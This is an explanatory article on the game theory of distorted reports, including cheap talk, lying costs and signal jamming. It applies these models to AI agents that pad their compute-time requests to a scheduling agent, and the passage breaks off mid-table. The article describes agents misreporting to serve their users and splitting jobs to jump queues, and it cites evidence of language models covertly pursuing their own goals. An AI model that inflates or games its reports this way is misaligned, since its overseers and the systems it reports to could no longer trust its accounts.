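# How AI Agents Respond to Reports They Expect to Be Distorted

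## What is a best response to a report you expect to be distorted?

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that deals with reports from interested parties. One agent has information, another has to act on it, and the two prefer slightly different actions. Employers reading letters of recommendation and investors reading a broker's ratings are both in this position. The reader usually has some idea which way the writer is biased and adjusts for it, and the writer usually knows this. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of such exchanges in 1982. The same problem now arises among AI agents, which report to one another on behalf of users with differing interests.

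Suppose a scheduling agent grants machine time on a computing cluster. Other agents, each working for a different user, tell it how many hours their jobs need, and it stops any job that reaches the end of its grant. One agent, the sender, knows its job needs 10 hours but reports 12 to the scheduler, the receiver, because its user would like two spare hours for side experiments and pays nothing for them. The sender is misreporting, because its report differs from its belief and is meant to change what the receiver does. The inflation, the amount by which the report exceeds the true value, is 2 hours. If the scheduler expects this and reads the 12 as a 10, it applies a discount of 2 hours.

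### Correcting the belief, the action or one's own reports

An agent's best response is the choice that best serves its aims, given what it expects the others to do. For the scheduler, the easiest response to expected inflation is to correct its belief by subtracting 2 and concluding that the job needs 10 hours. Crawford's *Deceived while Rational?* (2019) gives a comic example in which an archbishop urges Henry VI to endow a college with "really, really, really" liberal maintenance, and the king counts the "really"s and discounts for adverb inflation.

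The best response depends on both the corrected belief and how harmful each kind of mistake is. On the cluster, granting too little time is worse than granting too much. Suppose that half of the reports of 12 hours come from agents with 10-hour jobs and half from agents whose jobs need 12. The average need is then 11 hours. If the scheduler grants 11, half the time it wastes one hour, and the other half it kills the job at hour 11 and loses all its work, so the expected loss is 6 hours. If it grants 12, it wastes two hours half the time, for an expected loss of 1 hour. The scheduler should therefore grant the full 12 hours, even though it is right to distrust the report. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) has a similar asymmetry in its formal model of agents that request computing resources. An agent whose accepted report understates its job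 gets no value from the run and still has to pay.

The scheduler can also do more than adjust the size of the grant. If a test run revealed the true need for less than an hour of machine time, checking would be better than granting 12 hours without checking. The scheduler could also refuse long requests, move them down the queue or charge for the hours. Any of these gives senders something new to respond to. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes a search company that provided dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. The company relied on measured use rather than users' reports, but some users inflated the measurement by running loops that did no useful work.

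Discounting every report gives honest senders a reason to inflate theirs. If the scheduler takes 2 hours off every report, an agent that needs 10 hours and reports 10 will get 8, and its job will stop two hours before it finishes. Although this agent has misled nobody, its best response to the discount is to report 12. The scheduler bases its discount on all the reports it receives, and every agent chooses its report with that discount in mind, so their reports then shape the next discount.

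### Bias, lying costs and equilibrium

Bias is the gap between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the receiver. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) sets out the usual notation, in which $t$ is the true value and $a$ is the receiver's action. The receiver's payoff is $-(t-a)^2$, which is highest when the action matches the truth. The sender's is $-(t+b-a)^2$, which is highest when the action exceeds the truth by the bias $b$. In the example, $t$ is 10 and $b$ is 2, so granting 10 hours is best for the scheduler and granting 12 is best for the sender. These payoffs treat an hour too many and an hour too few as equally bad, which is plainly untrue given the rule about killing jobs. Theorists accept the simplification because it keeps the algebra short.

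Bias concerns what the sender wants and inflation concerns what it writes, though both are 2 hours here. They are equal only while the scheduler believes the report and misreporting has no downside for the sender. Bias can also be downward. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) study coding agents on a university's high-performance computing cluster. They consider what might happen if the cluster gave priority to short trial runs. An agent could cut a long job into pieces of, say, five minutes, save its progress between them and jump the queue each time.

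How much a sender inflates also depends on what it loses by inflating. Cheap talk consists of messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that bind nobody and that cannot be checked. The agents' reports are cheap talk if the scheduler never compares them with actual run times and nobody minds a false one. A lying cost is whatever a sender loses by departing from the truth. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, traces such costs to penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying evidence and plain aversion to lying. On the cluster, the counterparts might be a loss of priority for agents whose jobs keep finishing early, the work of faking a log to support the claim, and a model's trained reluctance to state falsehoods.

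Kartik multiplies the cost of a lie by a number $k$ that sets its intensity, and assumes that each further step away from the truth costs more than the last. If $m$ is the report, a simple version of the sender's payoff is

$$-(t+b-a)^2 - k(m-t)^2.$$

The first term is the sender's interest in the grant, and the second is the penalty for lying. When $k$ is zero, the second term vanishes and the report is cheap talk.

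An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the others' and expectations are correct. If agents add 2 hours and a scheduler subtracts 2, the scheduler has no reason to change, because its discount matches the inflation. Whether the agents have a reason to change depends on the lying cost. If reports are cheap talk, an agent that wants 12 hours but needs fewer would do better to claim 14, so adding 2 is not a best response and the arrangement is not an equilibrium. With a lying cost, it can be an equilibrium if a larger claim would cost the agent more than the extra hours are worth to it. Crawford stresses that the definition requires each player to choose sensibly and also makes the much stronger demand that the players' beliefs about one another fit together. Agents that meet for the first time may well choose sensibly without meeting that second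 requirement.

### Three kinds of sender

So far the senders have differed mainly in how many hours their jobs need, but they can also differ in their aims in reporting. A strategic sender reports whatever gets it the outcome it wants. A literal truth-teller always states the true value, however the receiver will read it. An accuracy-seeking sender chooses the report that it expects will lead the receiver to the true value.

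The table shows what each kind of sender reports when its job needs 10 hours. The strategic sender wants 12 hours and faces no penalty for lying. Every sender knows how the scheduler interprets reports, and the scheduler grants the hours it concludes the job needs.

| Sender | Report if the scheduler takes it at face value | Hours granted | Report if the scheduler subtracts 2 | Hours granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
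| Strategic | 12 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Literal truth-teller | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Accuracy-seeking | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

When the scheduler takes reports at face value, the literal truth-teller and the accuracy-seeking sender send the same report. Once the scheduler starts discounting, the literal truth-teller's true number leaves it with a false belief. The accuracy-seeking sender therefore reports a false number, which the scheduler discounts to the true one. Kartik makes the general point that a receiver who expects inflation will take a true statement to mean something lower than the truth.

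Calling both of these senders honest would hide the difference between them. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, given the accepted meaning of the words. Identifying a lie doesn't require knowing how the audience will interpret it, but identifying deception does, because a message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. Inflation that the receiver fully expects and discounts is therefore a lie but not deceptive.

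On these definitions, the accuracy-seeking sender's 12 is a lie but deceives nobody. It is also misreporting, since it departs from the sender's belief in order to change the grant. The literal truth-teller's 10 is true, but it is deceptive if the sender knows about the discount, because a report of 12 would have left the scheduler with the right figure. This is awkward for anyone who designs agents to be honest. An instruction never to state a falsehood sounds nearly the same as an instruction to leave the reader with a true belief, but with this scheduler the first leads to a report of 10 and the second to a report of 12.

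The accuracy-seeking policy depends on guessing how much the reader will discount the report. If the sender expects a discount of 2 and the scheduler applies none, the sender's report of 12 gets it 12 hours and misleads the scheduler after all. The sender could instead report 10 and add that the figure contains no padding. But a strategic sender can add the same words, without penalty if the messages themselves don't affect payoffs.

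### Misreporting, honest error and poor calibration

A report can also be wrong when nobody has misreported. An agent may sincerely believe that its job needs 12 hours and be mistaken, which is honest error. If its estimates err in the same direction over many jobs, it is poorly calibrated. For example, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked language models to forecast how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) each would use on a coding task, and all the models guessed too low on average. A scheduler that relied on forecasts like these would have to add hours, rather than subtract them as it does with an inflated request.

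A receiver can correct sincere and strategic distortions in the same way, by estimating the average gap from past jobs and removing it. An agent that sincerely believes 12 will keep reporting 12 after the scheduler starts to subtract 2, so the correction stays right as long as the agent's errors stay the same size. A strategic sender will raise its report to 14 once it learns of the correction, which makes the correction out of date. The receiver can test for this response by changing the discount, telling the senders, and checking whether their reports change. The test can't reveal why a sender adjusts, because senders who want the receiver to reach an accurate estimate adjust too.

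Padding on real supercomputers fits neither description neatly. *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates*, by Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, examines schedulers that require each user to estimate a job's run time. The schedulers use the estimate both as a forecast, to fit short jobs into gaps in the queue, and as a time limit, killing any job that runs past it. Tsafrir and colleagues suggest that users overestimate mainly because they fear their jobs will be killed. Someone who expects a job to take 10 hours and writes 12 is setting a time limit, and may have no wish to make the scheduler plan for 12 hours.

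Their remedy is to separate the two uses of the user's estimate. The estimate is still the job's time limit, but the scheduler plans with its own prediction, the average run time of the last two jobs the same user completed, and revises that prediction if the job outlasts it. The scheduler thus corrects its belief from the user's record instead of applying a fixed discount to the estimate. Users also have little reason to pad their estimates more, since they still get the time limit they asked for. If the scheduler cut the limit itself by 2 hours, they would have a reason to add the 2 hours back. So whether senders react to a correction depends partly on whether it affects something they care about.

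### Why the question arises for AI agents

Many AI systems now have the structure of the scheduling example. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a common design in which a supervising agent splits up a task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their reports. Each of those agents has seen material that the supervisor has not, and a supervisor that read all of it would lose much of the benefit of delegating. The paper also cites evidence that language models sometimes covertly pursue goals of their own. In the scheduling example, even an agent that faithfully does what its user wants has a bias relative to the scheduler, because users compete for the same hours.

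Agents already make requests of this kind in large numbers. Zheng and colleagues collected logs from Harvard's research cluster between July 7 and August 1, 2026. Users who ran coding agents made up 19.5% of observed users and accounted for 55.8% of the jobs submitted. Each job submission must specify processors, memory and running time in advance. Requests that are too large leave the scheduler less room for other work, and requests that are too small lead to failures or timeouts. Harvard's scheduler is conventional software, so the example goes beyond current practice there by using an agent as the scheduler.

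The agents in those logs came from a short list of products, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot, and many such products run on the same few models. This probably affects the discount, because agents that run on the same model may all pad their requests alike, while people pad in different ways and no one person changes the average much. A single habit shared by the agents could therefore set the discount for everyone on the cluster, and a model update could suddenly change it. Keeping a separate discount for each account would only partly help, because agents work under their users' accounts, so the same discount would apply to the agents' requests and the users' own.

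## Why does inflation persist when everyone corrects for it?

Agents that add 2 hours to every request can't mislead a scheduler that subtracts 2. Padding gains them nothing, and if it takes any effort or carries any risk, they would all be better off if none of them padded. They may keep padding because the scheduler would still subtract 2 hours from the requests of an agent that stopped on its own.

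How much the receiver learns from inflated reports depends on what it knows about the senders' motives and on how much lying harms them. If lying harms the senders and the receiver knows how strong their motive to exaggerate is, it can usually work back to the true value. If motives vary and the receiver can't see them, its correction is right only on average. If lying does the senders no harm, no fixed correction can be right, and they can convey only a rough range.

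### A motive the receiver knows

Suppose that a sender gains $w$ for each unit by which it raises the receiver's estimate, and pays $\frac{c}{2}d^2$ to inflate its report by $d$. Unlike the agent that wanted 12 hours and no more, this sender always prefers a higher estimate. The receiver can't observe $d$, so it subtracts the inflation it expects, $D$. If the true value is $t$, the report is $t+d$, the estimate is $t+d-D$, and the sender's payoff is

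$$w(t+d-D)-\frac{c}{2}d^2.$$

A little more inflation gains the sender $w$ per unit and costs it $cd$ per unit. It therefore keeps inflating until $cd=w$, which gives

$$d=\frac{w}{c}.$$

The discount $D$ has dropped out because it lowers the estimate by the same amount whatever the sender reports, so it gives the sender no reason to change its inflation. A receiver that knows $w$ and $c$ can do the same calculation and set $D=w/c$. Its expectation is then correct, and the arrangement is an equilibrium.

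With $w=1$ and $c=0.5$, the inflation is 2. A sender whose true value is 10 reports 12, and the receiver discounts it to 10. The table gives the sender's payoff from reporting honestly and from inflating, with and without this discount.

| Sender's report | Payoff if the receiver subtracts nothing | Payoff if the receiver subtracts 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

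Reporting 12 is better for the sender by 1 in both columns. The sender ends up with 9, although it would have 10 if it reported honestly and the receiver believed it. Switching to honest reports wouldn't get it to 10, because the receiver would read its honest 10 as an 8. A promise to stop inflating would help only if the receiver could check it, because if the receiver believed the promise, the sender could get 11 by breaking it.

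The inflation costs the sender $w^2/2c$, so a lower lying-cost parameter $c$ leaves the sender worse off. If $c$ were 0.05, the sender would report a true 10 as 30, at a cost of 10, and the receiver would still read the report as 10. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, prove a related result in a richer model, where the official language fits the facts imperfectly and senders also incur a cost for leaving the receiver with a false belief. As the lying cost shrinks towards zero, reports come to reveal everything the sender knows, while the inflation and its cost to the sender grow without limit. They add that a sender in this position would probably refuse to report if it could.

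This depends on each further step from the truth adding a larger penalty than the last. If the penalty has a ceiling, a sender that has already reached it can exaggerate further without added penalty. *Private Languages* (2026) describes work by Caskey on bounded penalties in which senders with low values may all send the same report, and under some conditions only two messages remain in use.

### Managers and the stock market

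Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, used this kind of reasoning to show that company managers may sacrifice good investments even when investors see through inflated profits, and that the problem gets worse the more managers care about the current share price. This contradicted the economist Michael Jensen, who had argued in 1986 that managers who neglect the long term do so because they care too little about the share price or misunderstand it. On Jensen's view, investors can see through inflated profits, so a manager who wants a high share price will simply run the company well.

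In Stein's model, a firm's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part. Investors see only the total, so they treat high earnings this year as a sign of high earnings to come. A manager can raise this year's total by cutting spending, such as on extra staff to look after clients, that outsiders can't distinguish from ordinary costs. The firm then earns less next year. Stein describes this as borrowing from future earnings. Economists call the general practice signal jamming, because the manager interferes with the evidence that others use to judge the firm.

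The manager plans to sell a fraction $\pi$ of their shares at the current price and keep the rest. When this year's earnings rise by a dollar, investors raise their forecast for every later year by $\alpha_0$ dollars. At a discount rate of $r$, that adds $\alpha_0/r$ to the price. In equilibrium, the manager borrows up to the point where one more dollar of earnings now takes this much from next year's:

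$$\frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1+\frac{\pi\alpha_0}{r}\right).$$

If a manager sells no shares, $\pi=0$ and the expression equals $1+r$, the efficient level. Suppose instead that the manager sells 10% of their shares, $r$ is 10% and $\alpha_0$ is 0.5. The expression is then about 1.83, so the manager will give up $1.83 next year to show one more dollar now. They therefore pass up hidden investments that would return as much as 83%, although investors require only 10%.

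Investors know all this and subtract the borrowed amount when they judge the firm. The share price is therefore correct, but the firm is worth less than it could be. Stein points out the fallacy in thinking that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying." The sacrifice also doesn't give investors better information, since they would have learned as much from uninflated earnings.

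Evidence on how often managers cut investment to raise their share price is hard to find. Jensen noted that share prices tend to rise when firms announce new investment, which seems to show that managers have nothing to fear from investing. Stein replies that prices would also rise if managers accepted only projects with unusually high returns. Accounting data can't easily settle the matter, because managers are most likely to cut spending that accounts don't show separately. Stein also cites a survey of about 500 major American and Japanese companies, in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. This suggests that executives in the two countries face different pressures, but it doesn't measure how much investment they gave up.

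### What happens at the ends of the scale

So far a sender could always claim a little more, but many real scales have a top, such as a perfect grade or the longest job a cluster will accept. Kartik analyzes the case where true values and claims both lie between 0 and 1. His sender has the payoff introduced earlier, with a target action of $t+b$ and a penalty of $k$ times the square of its inflation. On a scale with no ends, there is an equilibrium in which every sender inflates by $b/k$, for much the same reason as before.

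On a scale that starts at 0, a sender with that value has no reason to inflate, because the receiver can't think any worse of it. Senders a little higher up do have to inflate, or those below would imitate them. Let $\rho(t)$ be the claim that a sender with value $t$ makes. If this sender copies the claim of one whose value is higher by a tiny amount $\delta$, it gains $2b\delta$ from the higher action and pays an extra $2k(\rho-t)\rho'\delta$ for the bigger lie, where $\rho'$ is the rate at which claims rise with true values. In equilibrium the gain and the cost must be equal, so

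$$\rho'=\frac{b}{k(\rho-t)}.$$

When claims are close to the truth, the penalty for exaggerating a little more is small, so claims have to rise steeply with true values to deter senders with lower values from copying them. As inflation approaches $b/k$, claims rise at nearly the same rate as true values, so inflation levels off. With a bias of 0.12 and $k=1$, a sender whose value is 0.023 adds 0.06 and claims 0.083, and by the middle of the scale everyone adds about 0.12.

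A sender at 0.95 would need to claim 1.07, which is above the maximum of 1. Kartik shows that in equilibrium the high-value senders all claim the maximum instead. With these numbers, every sender above about 0.83 claims to be a 1. The receiver reads that claim as 0.92, the average of the group, even when the claim is true.

The sender at the boundary is indifferent between claiming about 0.95 and claiming 1, because its combined loss from the action and the lie is about 0.029 either way. If it claims about 0.95, the receiver identifies it correctly. If it claims 1, it gets an action closer to its target but tells a bigger lie. No sender claims anything between 0.95 and 1.

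The group at the top grows as lying gets easier. When $k$ falls from 1 to 0.25, the group starts at about 0.56 instead of 0.83. Below that point the receiver still recovers every value exactly, though the senders inflate by up to 0.42. So when the scale has a maximum, easy lying deprives the receiver of information as well as using up the senders' effort. Something similar might happen with a scheduler that has a maximum request length. Requests could bunch at the maximum, making it hard to tell which jobs need that long.

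### Motives that vary from sender to sender

A scheduler is unlikely to know how badly each agent wants extra hours. One user may be facing a deadline while another doesn't care. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) modeled this problem, again with managers reporting earnings to investors. *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) and *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 6* (Smith) both give the derivation.

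In a simple version, the sender knows the true value exactly. True values have variance $s$ across senders, and $w$, the strength of the motive, has variance $v$. Both follow bell curves and are unrelated to each other. The receiver knows these distributions but can't see any particular sender's $w$. A high report may come from a high value or from a strong motive, so the receiver raises its estimate by only a fraction $\beta$ of each extra unit in the report. A unit of inflation is then worth $\beta w$ to the sender, which inflates by

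$$d=\frac{\beta w}{c}.$$

Reports now differ for two reasons. Differences in true values contribute $s$ to their variance, and differences in motives contribute $v\beta^2/c^2$. The best weight for the receiver to put on a report is the share of the variance that comes from true values:

$$\beta=\frac{s}{s+v\beta^2/c^2}.$$

The weight appears on both sides of the equation because it affects how much senders inflate, which in turn determines the right weight. Take $s=4$, $v=1$ and $c=0.5$. If the receiver gave reports full weight, senders would inflate by $2w$, motives would add as much variance to the reports as true values do, and the right weight would be 0.5. If the receiver used 0.5 instead, senders would inflate by $w$, and the right weight would be 0.8. The weight the receiver uses matches the right weight at about 0.68.

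Suppose the average true value is 10 and the average $w$ is 1, so average inflation is 1.36. Consider three senders whose true value is 10. One with $w=1$ reports 11.36, and the receiver reads it correctly as 10. One with $w=2$ reports 12.73, and the receiver reads it as 10.93. One with $w=0$ honestly reports 10, and the receiver reads it as 9.07, so uncertainty about motives harms a sender that has no wish to mislead. The receiver's reasoning is correct, but it can't tell which of the three senders it is facing, so it corrects for the average one.

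After reading the report, the receiver still has a share $1-\beta$ of its original uncertainty, or about 32% here. Studying senders in general wouldn't reduce this, because the receiver already knows how motives are distributed. It would need to learn something about the particular sender's motive. The next table shows how the outcome changes with the cost of lying when $s$, $v$ and the average $w$ are the same as before.

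| Cost $c$ | Inflation if every sender has $w=1$ | Average inflation if $w$ varies | Weight $\beta$ if $w$ varies | Uncertainty left if $w$ varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.36 | 0.68 | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 15% |

If every sender has the same known motive, the receiver learns the true value in every row, and the difficulty of lying affects only how much the senders waste. When motives vary, the receiver also loses information if lying is easy. Average inflation is lower in every row when motives vary, because senders gain less by inflating a report that the receiver partly ignores. Average inflation can therefore be a misleading measure of a reporting system, since it may be low because the reports have little influence.

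Varying motives also change who pays for the practice. With a common known motive, the ability to inflate makes every sender worse off. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, as Nguyen shows, it changes a sender's payoff by

$$\frac{\beta^2}{2c}\left[(w-\mu)^2-\mu^2\right]$$

on average over true values, where $\mu$ is the average $w$. With the numbers used here, a sender with $w=1$ loses about 0.47, while one with $w=3$ gains about 1.4. The receiver's discount reflects the average motive, so it is too small for senders with much stronger ones. They would have reason to oppose a ban on inflation, even one that cost nothing to enforce.

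The model predicts that a report should carry more weight when the receiver knows more about the sender's motive. Smith lists several tests of the theory, including one by Ferri, Zheng and Zou. In 2006, US rules made fuller disclosure of managers' pay mandatory, so investors knew more about what each manager stood to gain. Share prices at the affected firms then responded more strongly to reported earnings than share prices at comparison firms did. This supports the predicted direction of the effect, though it can't confirm the exact formula.

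### Messages that cost nothing

When lying carries no penalty, a sender that always wants a higher estimate can't communicate its value at all. Smith proves this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9 Cheap Talk*. If two messages led to different estimates, every sender would choose the one that led to the higher estimate. By contrast, even the smallest penalty for lying lets the sender communicate its value fully, as long as the receiver knows the sender's motive and the scale has no upper limit.

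When lying carries no penalty, messages can convey information only if the sender's and receiver's interests partly coincide. Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied this case for senders that want the receiver's action to be somewhat higher than the receiver would like, but not as high as possible. In their best-known example, the true value $t$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver's target is again $t$, the sender's is $t+b$, and each side's loss is the squared distance between the action and its target.

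A fixed exaggeration can't be an equilibrium here, just as adding 2 hours wasn't one when the agents' reports were cheap talk. If the receiver subtracts $D$ from every report, the sender gets exactly the action it wants by adding $D+b$ to the true value. The discount is then correct only if $D$ equals $D+b$, which is impossible when $b$ is positive. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, note that announcing the true value plus the bias reveals the true value and so can't be an equilibrium, although the language models they tested mostly did just that.

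Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose that senders say only which of several ranges, or cells, their value falls in. The receiver responds with the midpoint of the cell. A sender on the boundary between two cells must be indifferent between the two midpoints, or senders just to one side of it would switch. Since losses are symmetrical, its target has to lie exactly halfway between them. If the boundary is at $t$, the lower cell has length $\ell_1$ and the upper cell has length $\ell_2$, then the midpoints are $t-\ell_1/2$ and $t+\ell_2/2$. The target is $t+b$, so

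$$b+\frac{\ell_1}{2}=\frac{\ell_2}{2}-b, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \ell_2=\ell_1+4b.$$

Each cell must be longer than the one below it by $4b$. If there are $N$ cells, their lengths add up to $N\ell_1+2bN(N-1)$, and this total must equal 1. The first cell therefore has length

$$\ell_1=\frac{1-2bN(N-1)}{N}.$$

This length has to be positive, so the number of cells $N$ must satisfy $2bN(N-1) < 1$. For a bias $b$ of 0.12, the left side is 0.48 with two cells and 1.44 with three, so there can be at most two. With two cells, the first has length $(1-0.48)/2=0.26$. Senders whose value is below 0.26 send one message, and the receiver acts as if the value were 0.13. Senders whose value is above 0.26 send the other, and the receiver acts as if it were 0.63. A sender whose value is exactly 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from each of the receiver's two actions.

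Vagueness works because it removes the option of exaggerating slightly. A sender at 0.20 would like an action of 0.32 and would exaggerate its report to get it. But the only actions available are 0.13, which is 0.19 too low, and 0.63, which is 0.31 too high, so it sends the lower message, which is true. The cells get wider towards the top for the same reason. Senders want an action above their true value, so if the midpoints of two neighbouring cells were equally far from the boundary, senders just below the boundary would choose the higher message. The upper midpoint therefore has to be further away.

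Every informative equilibrium in this model divides the scale into separate stretches, as the two-cell arrangement does. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, proves this by taking any two actions that senders can bring about in equilibrium. Some sender is indifferent between them. Everyone with a lower value prefers the lower action and everyone with a higher value prefers the higher one, so the senders behind each action occupy their own stretch. The lower action is an average of values no higher than the indifferent sender's true value, so it can't exceed that value. The sender's target is $b$ above the true value, and therefore at least $b$ above the lower action. Since the target is halfway between the two actions, they must be at least $2b$ apart, and only a limited number of actions that far apart can fit on the scale.

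If $N$ cells are possible, so is any smaller number. Crawford and Sobel's theorem that these equilibria exist is correct, but their original proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) identified and repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculate the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The last column below shows the receiver's expected squared error as a share of the expected squared error with no message.

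| Bias $b$ | Largest number of cells | Receiver's expected squared error | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 32% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 42% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 | 100% |

A bias of 0.01 already reduces communication to seven cells, the widest of which covers more than a quarter of the scale. In Kartik's model with $k=1$, by contrast, the receiver recovers every value below 0.83 even at a bias of 0.12, and less than 1% of the uncertainty remains. The sender has the same aims in both models when the bias is 0.12, so the difference at that bias comes entirely from the penalty for lying.

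Being able to lie without penalty doesn't benefit the sender on average either. In any of these equilibria, the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus $b^2$. At a bias of 0.12, the sender's expected loss is 0.0496, but it would be only 0.0144 if the sender could commit to revealing the exact value. A sender whose value is 0.9, for example, gets an action of 0.63. It would prove its value if it could, but its message can't do that, because every sender above 0.26 could send the same one.

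Agents don't inflate their reports, however, when the possible true values are far enough apart. Suppose jobs on the cluster need either 10 or 20 hours, and each agent wants 2 hours more than its job needs. An agent with a 10-hour job wants 12 hours but can only get 10 or 20, so it prefers 10 and tells the truth, even though lying carries no penalty. Wolitzky points out that this only works because the agent can't exaggerate slightly, and that it stops working as the possible values get closer together.

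### Messages that mean nothing

A babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information, always exists. If the receiver ignores every message and acts on the average value of 0.5, a sender can't influence it and has no reason to choose its words with care. If senders choose their words without regard to the truth, the receiver is right to ignore them. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, even when their interests are close enough to support seven cells. Theory therefore gives only an upper limit on how much information agents will share, and they may settle anywhere between that limit and nothing.

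Crawford and Sobel suggested that people would tend to settle on the most informative equilibrium, since both sides prefer it before the sender learns the true value. Wolitzky describes a later argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that supports this choice. A sender with the lowest possible value should be able to say so and be believed, because senders with higher values have little reason to pretend theirs is the lowest. With a bias of 0.12, the lowest sender wants an action of 0.12. In the babbling equilibrium it gets 0.5, so it would rather reveal its value and get an action of 0. In the two-cell equilibrium it gets 0.13, which is so close to what it wants that it has no reason to reveal its value. The argument rules out babbling in this example, but it assumes that the receiver would believe the sender.

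Very small lying costs can produce the same two cells. Under Kartik's assumptions, if the bias is 0.12 and $k$ is below about 0.014, there is an equilibrium in which every sender makes a claim that literally means 1. Senders above and below 0.26 differ only in how they phrase it, as when one referee writes "outstanding" and another "truly outstanding". Someone who took the words literally would think everybody had claimed the maximum, but a receiver who knew the code would learn as much as in the cheap-talk equilibrium.

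Agents that learn by trial and error may never settle on cells. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replaced Crawford and Sobel's sender with a simple reinforcement-learning program. The program keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message for each true value, and favours the messages with the highest estimates. The receiver knows how the program currently chooses messages and responds optimally. Calvano and colleagues prove that when the sender has a bias, no pattern of messages is stable, including the Crawford–Sobel cells.

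In the simulations, the sender usually sends a single message for all values above some threshold. Below the threshold it reveals values almost exactly, but it keeps shifting to the message that belongs to the next value up. The receiver reinterprets the messages each time, and the cycle continues. Both do better than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium, so that equilibrium doesn't limit how well learning agents can communicate while their language is still changing. This result probably depends on the receiver keeping up, because a receiver that relied on outdated meanings would take inflated messages too literally.

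## How does distortion reach agents who want to be honest?

Agents that don't want to mislead may still send false reports because other senders are biased. A sender that wants the receiver to reach the right value has to add whatever it expects the receiver to subtract, which pushes its report in the direction of the bias. Fear of looking biased pushes reports the other way, since a sender may hold back a true report that biased senders would also make.

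### Adding what the receiver will subtract

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A share $p$ of senders inflates every report by $d$, and the rest try to be accurate. The receiver knows $p$ and $d$ but can't tell which senders inflate. It also has a very wide prior, meaning that before reading a report it considers a great range of true values about equally likely. A high report is therefore no more likely to be inflated than a low one, and the receiver can only subtract the average inflation from every report.

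Suppose $p=0.2$, $d=2$, and the accuracy-seeking senders start by reporting the truth. Average inflation is $pd=0.4$, so the receiver subtracts 0.4 from every report. It then reads the truthful senders 0.4 too low and the inflators 1.6 too high. The errors cancel on average, but every reading is wrong.

Accuracy-seeking senders that learn of the discount will add 0.4 to their reports. Average inflation then rises to $0.2\times 2+0.8\times 0.4=0.72$, and the receiver raises its discount to match. The accuracy-seeking senders respond by adding 0.72, which raises the average again. If they add $x_k$ after $k$ rounds of this, then

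$$x_{k+1}=pd+(1-p)x_k, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x_k=d\left[1-(1-p)^k\right].$$

The table follows the process. The last column is for a lone literal truth-teller, whose reports are too few to affect the average.

| Rounds | Accuracy-seeking senders add | Receiver subtracts | Error for accuracy-seeking senders | Error for inflators | Error for a literal truth-teller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
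| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | +1.60 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.72 | −0.32 | +1.28 | −0.72 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.98 | −0.26 | +1.02 | −0.98 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.18 | −0.20 | +0.82 | −1.18 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.83 | −0.04 | +0.17 | −1.83 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The receiver's discount is an average that includes the inflators, so it always exceeds what the accuracy-seeking senders add to offset it. The process stops only when everyone adds 2. By then, the receiver's estimate from a literally true report is 2 too low, five times the error at the start, although the share of inflators hasn't changed.

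The receiver gains when accuracy-seeking senders inflate their reports too. Its average squared error was 0.64 when four fifths of the reports were true, and it falls to zero once they are all false by the same amount. The inflators also lose their whole advantage. So a receiver that only wants to get the values right has no reason to want accuracy-seeking senders to go back to reporting truthfully while the inflators keep inflating.

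The share of inflators affects how long the process takes but not where it ends. With 20% inflators, the other senders go nine tenths of the way in 11 rounds. With 1%, they need 230. It seems implausible that one inflator in a hundred could eventually corrupt everyone else's reports, and a small lying cost is enough to prevent it. Suppose each accuracy-seeking sender chooses its inflation $x$ to minimize

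$$(x-D)^2+\kappa x^2,$$

where $D$ is the receiver's discount and $\kappa$ is the weight the sender puts on its own inflation relative to being misread. Its best choice is $x=D/(1+\kappa)$. The discount is still the average inflation, $pd+(1-p)x$, and the two conditions together give

$$x=\frac{pd}{p+\kappa}.$$

The outcome therefore depends on how the share of inflators compares with the aversion to lying. The next table shows where accuracy-seeking senders settle when $d=2$.

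| Share of inflators $p$ | No lying cost | $\kappa=0.01$ | $\kappa=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
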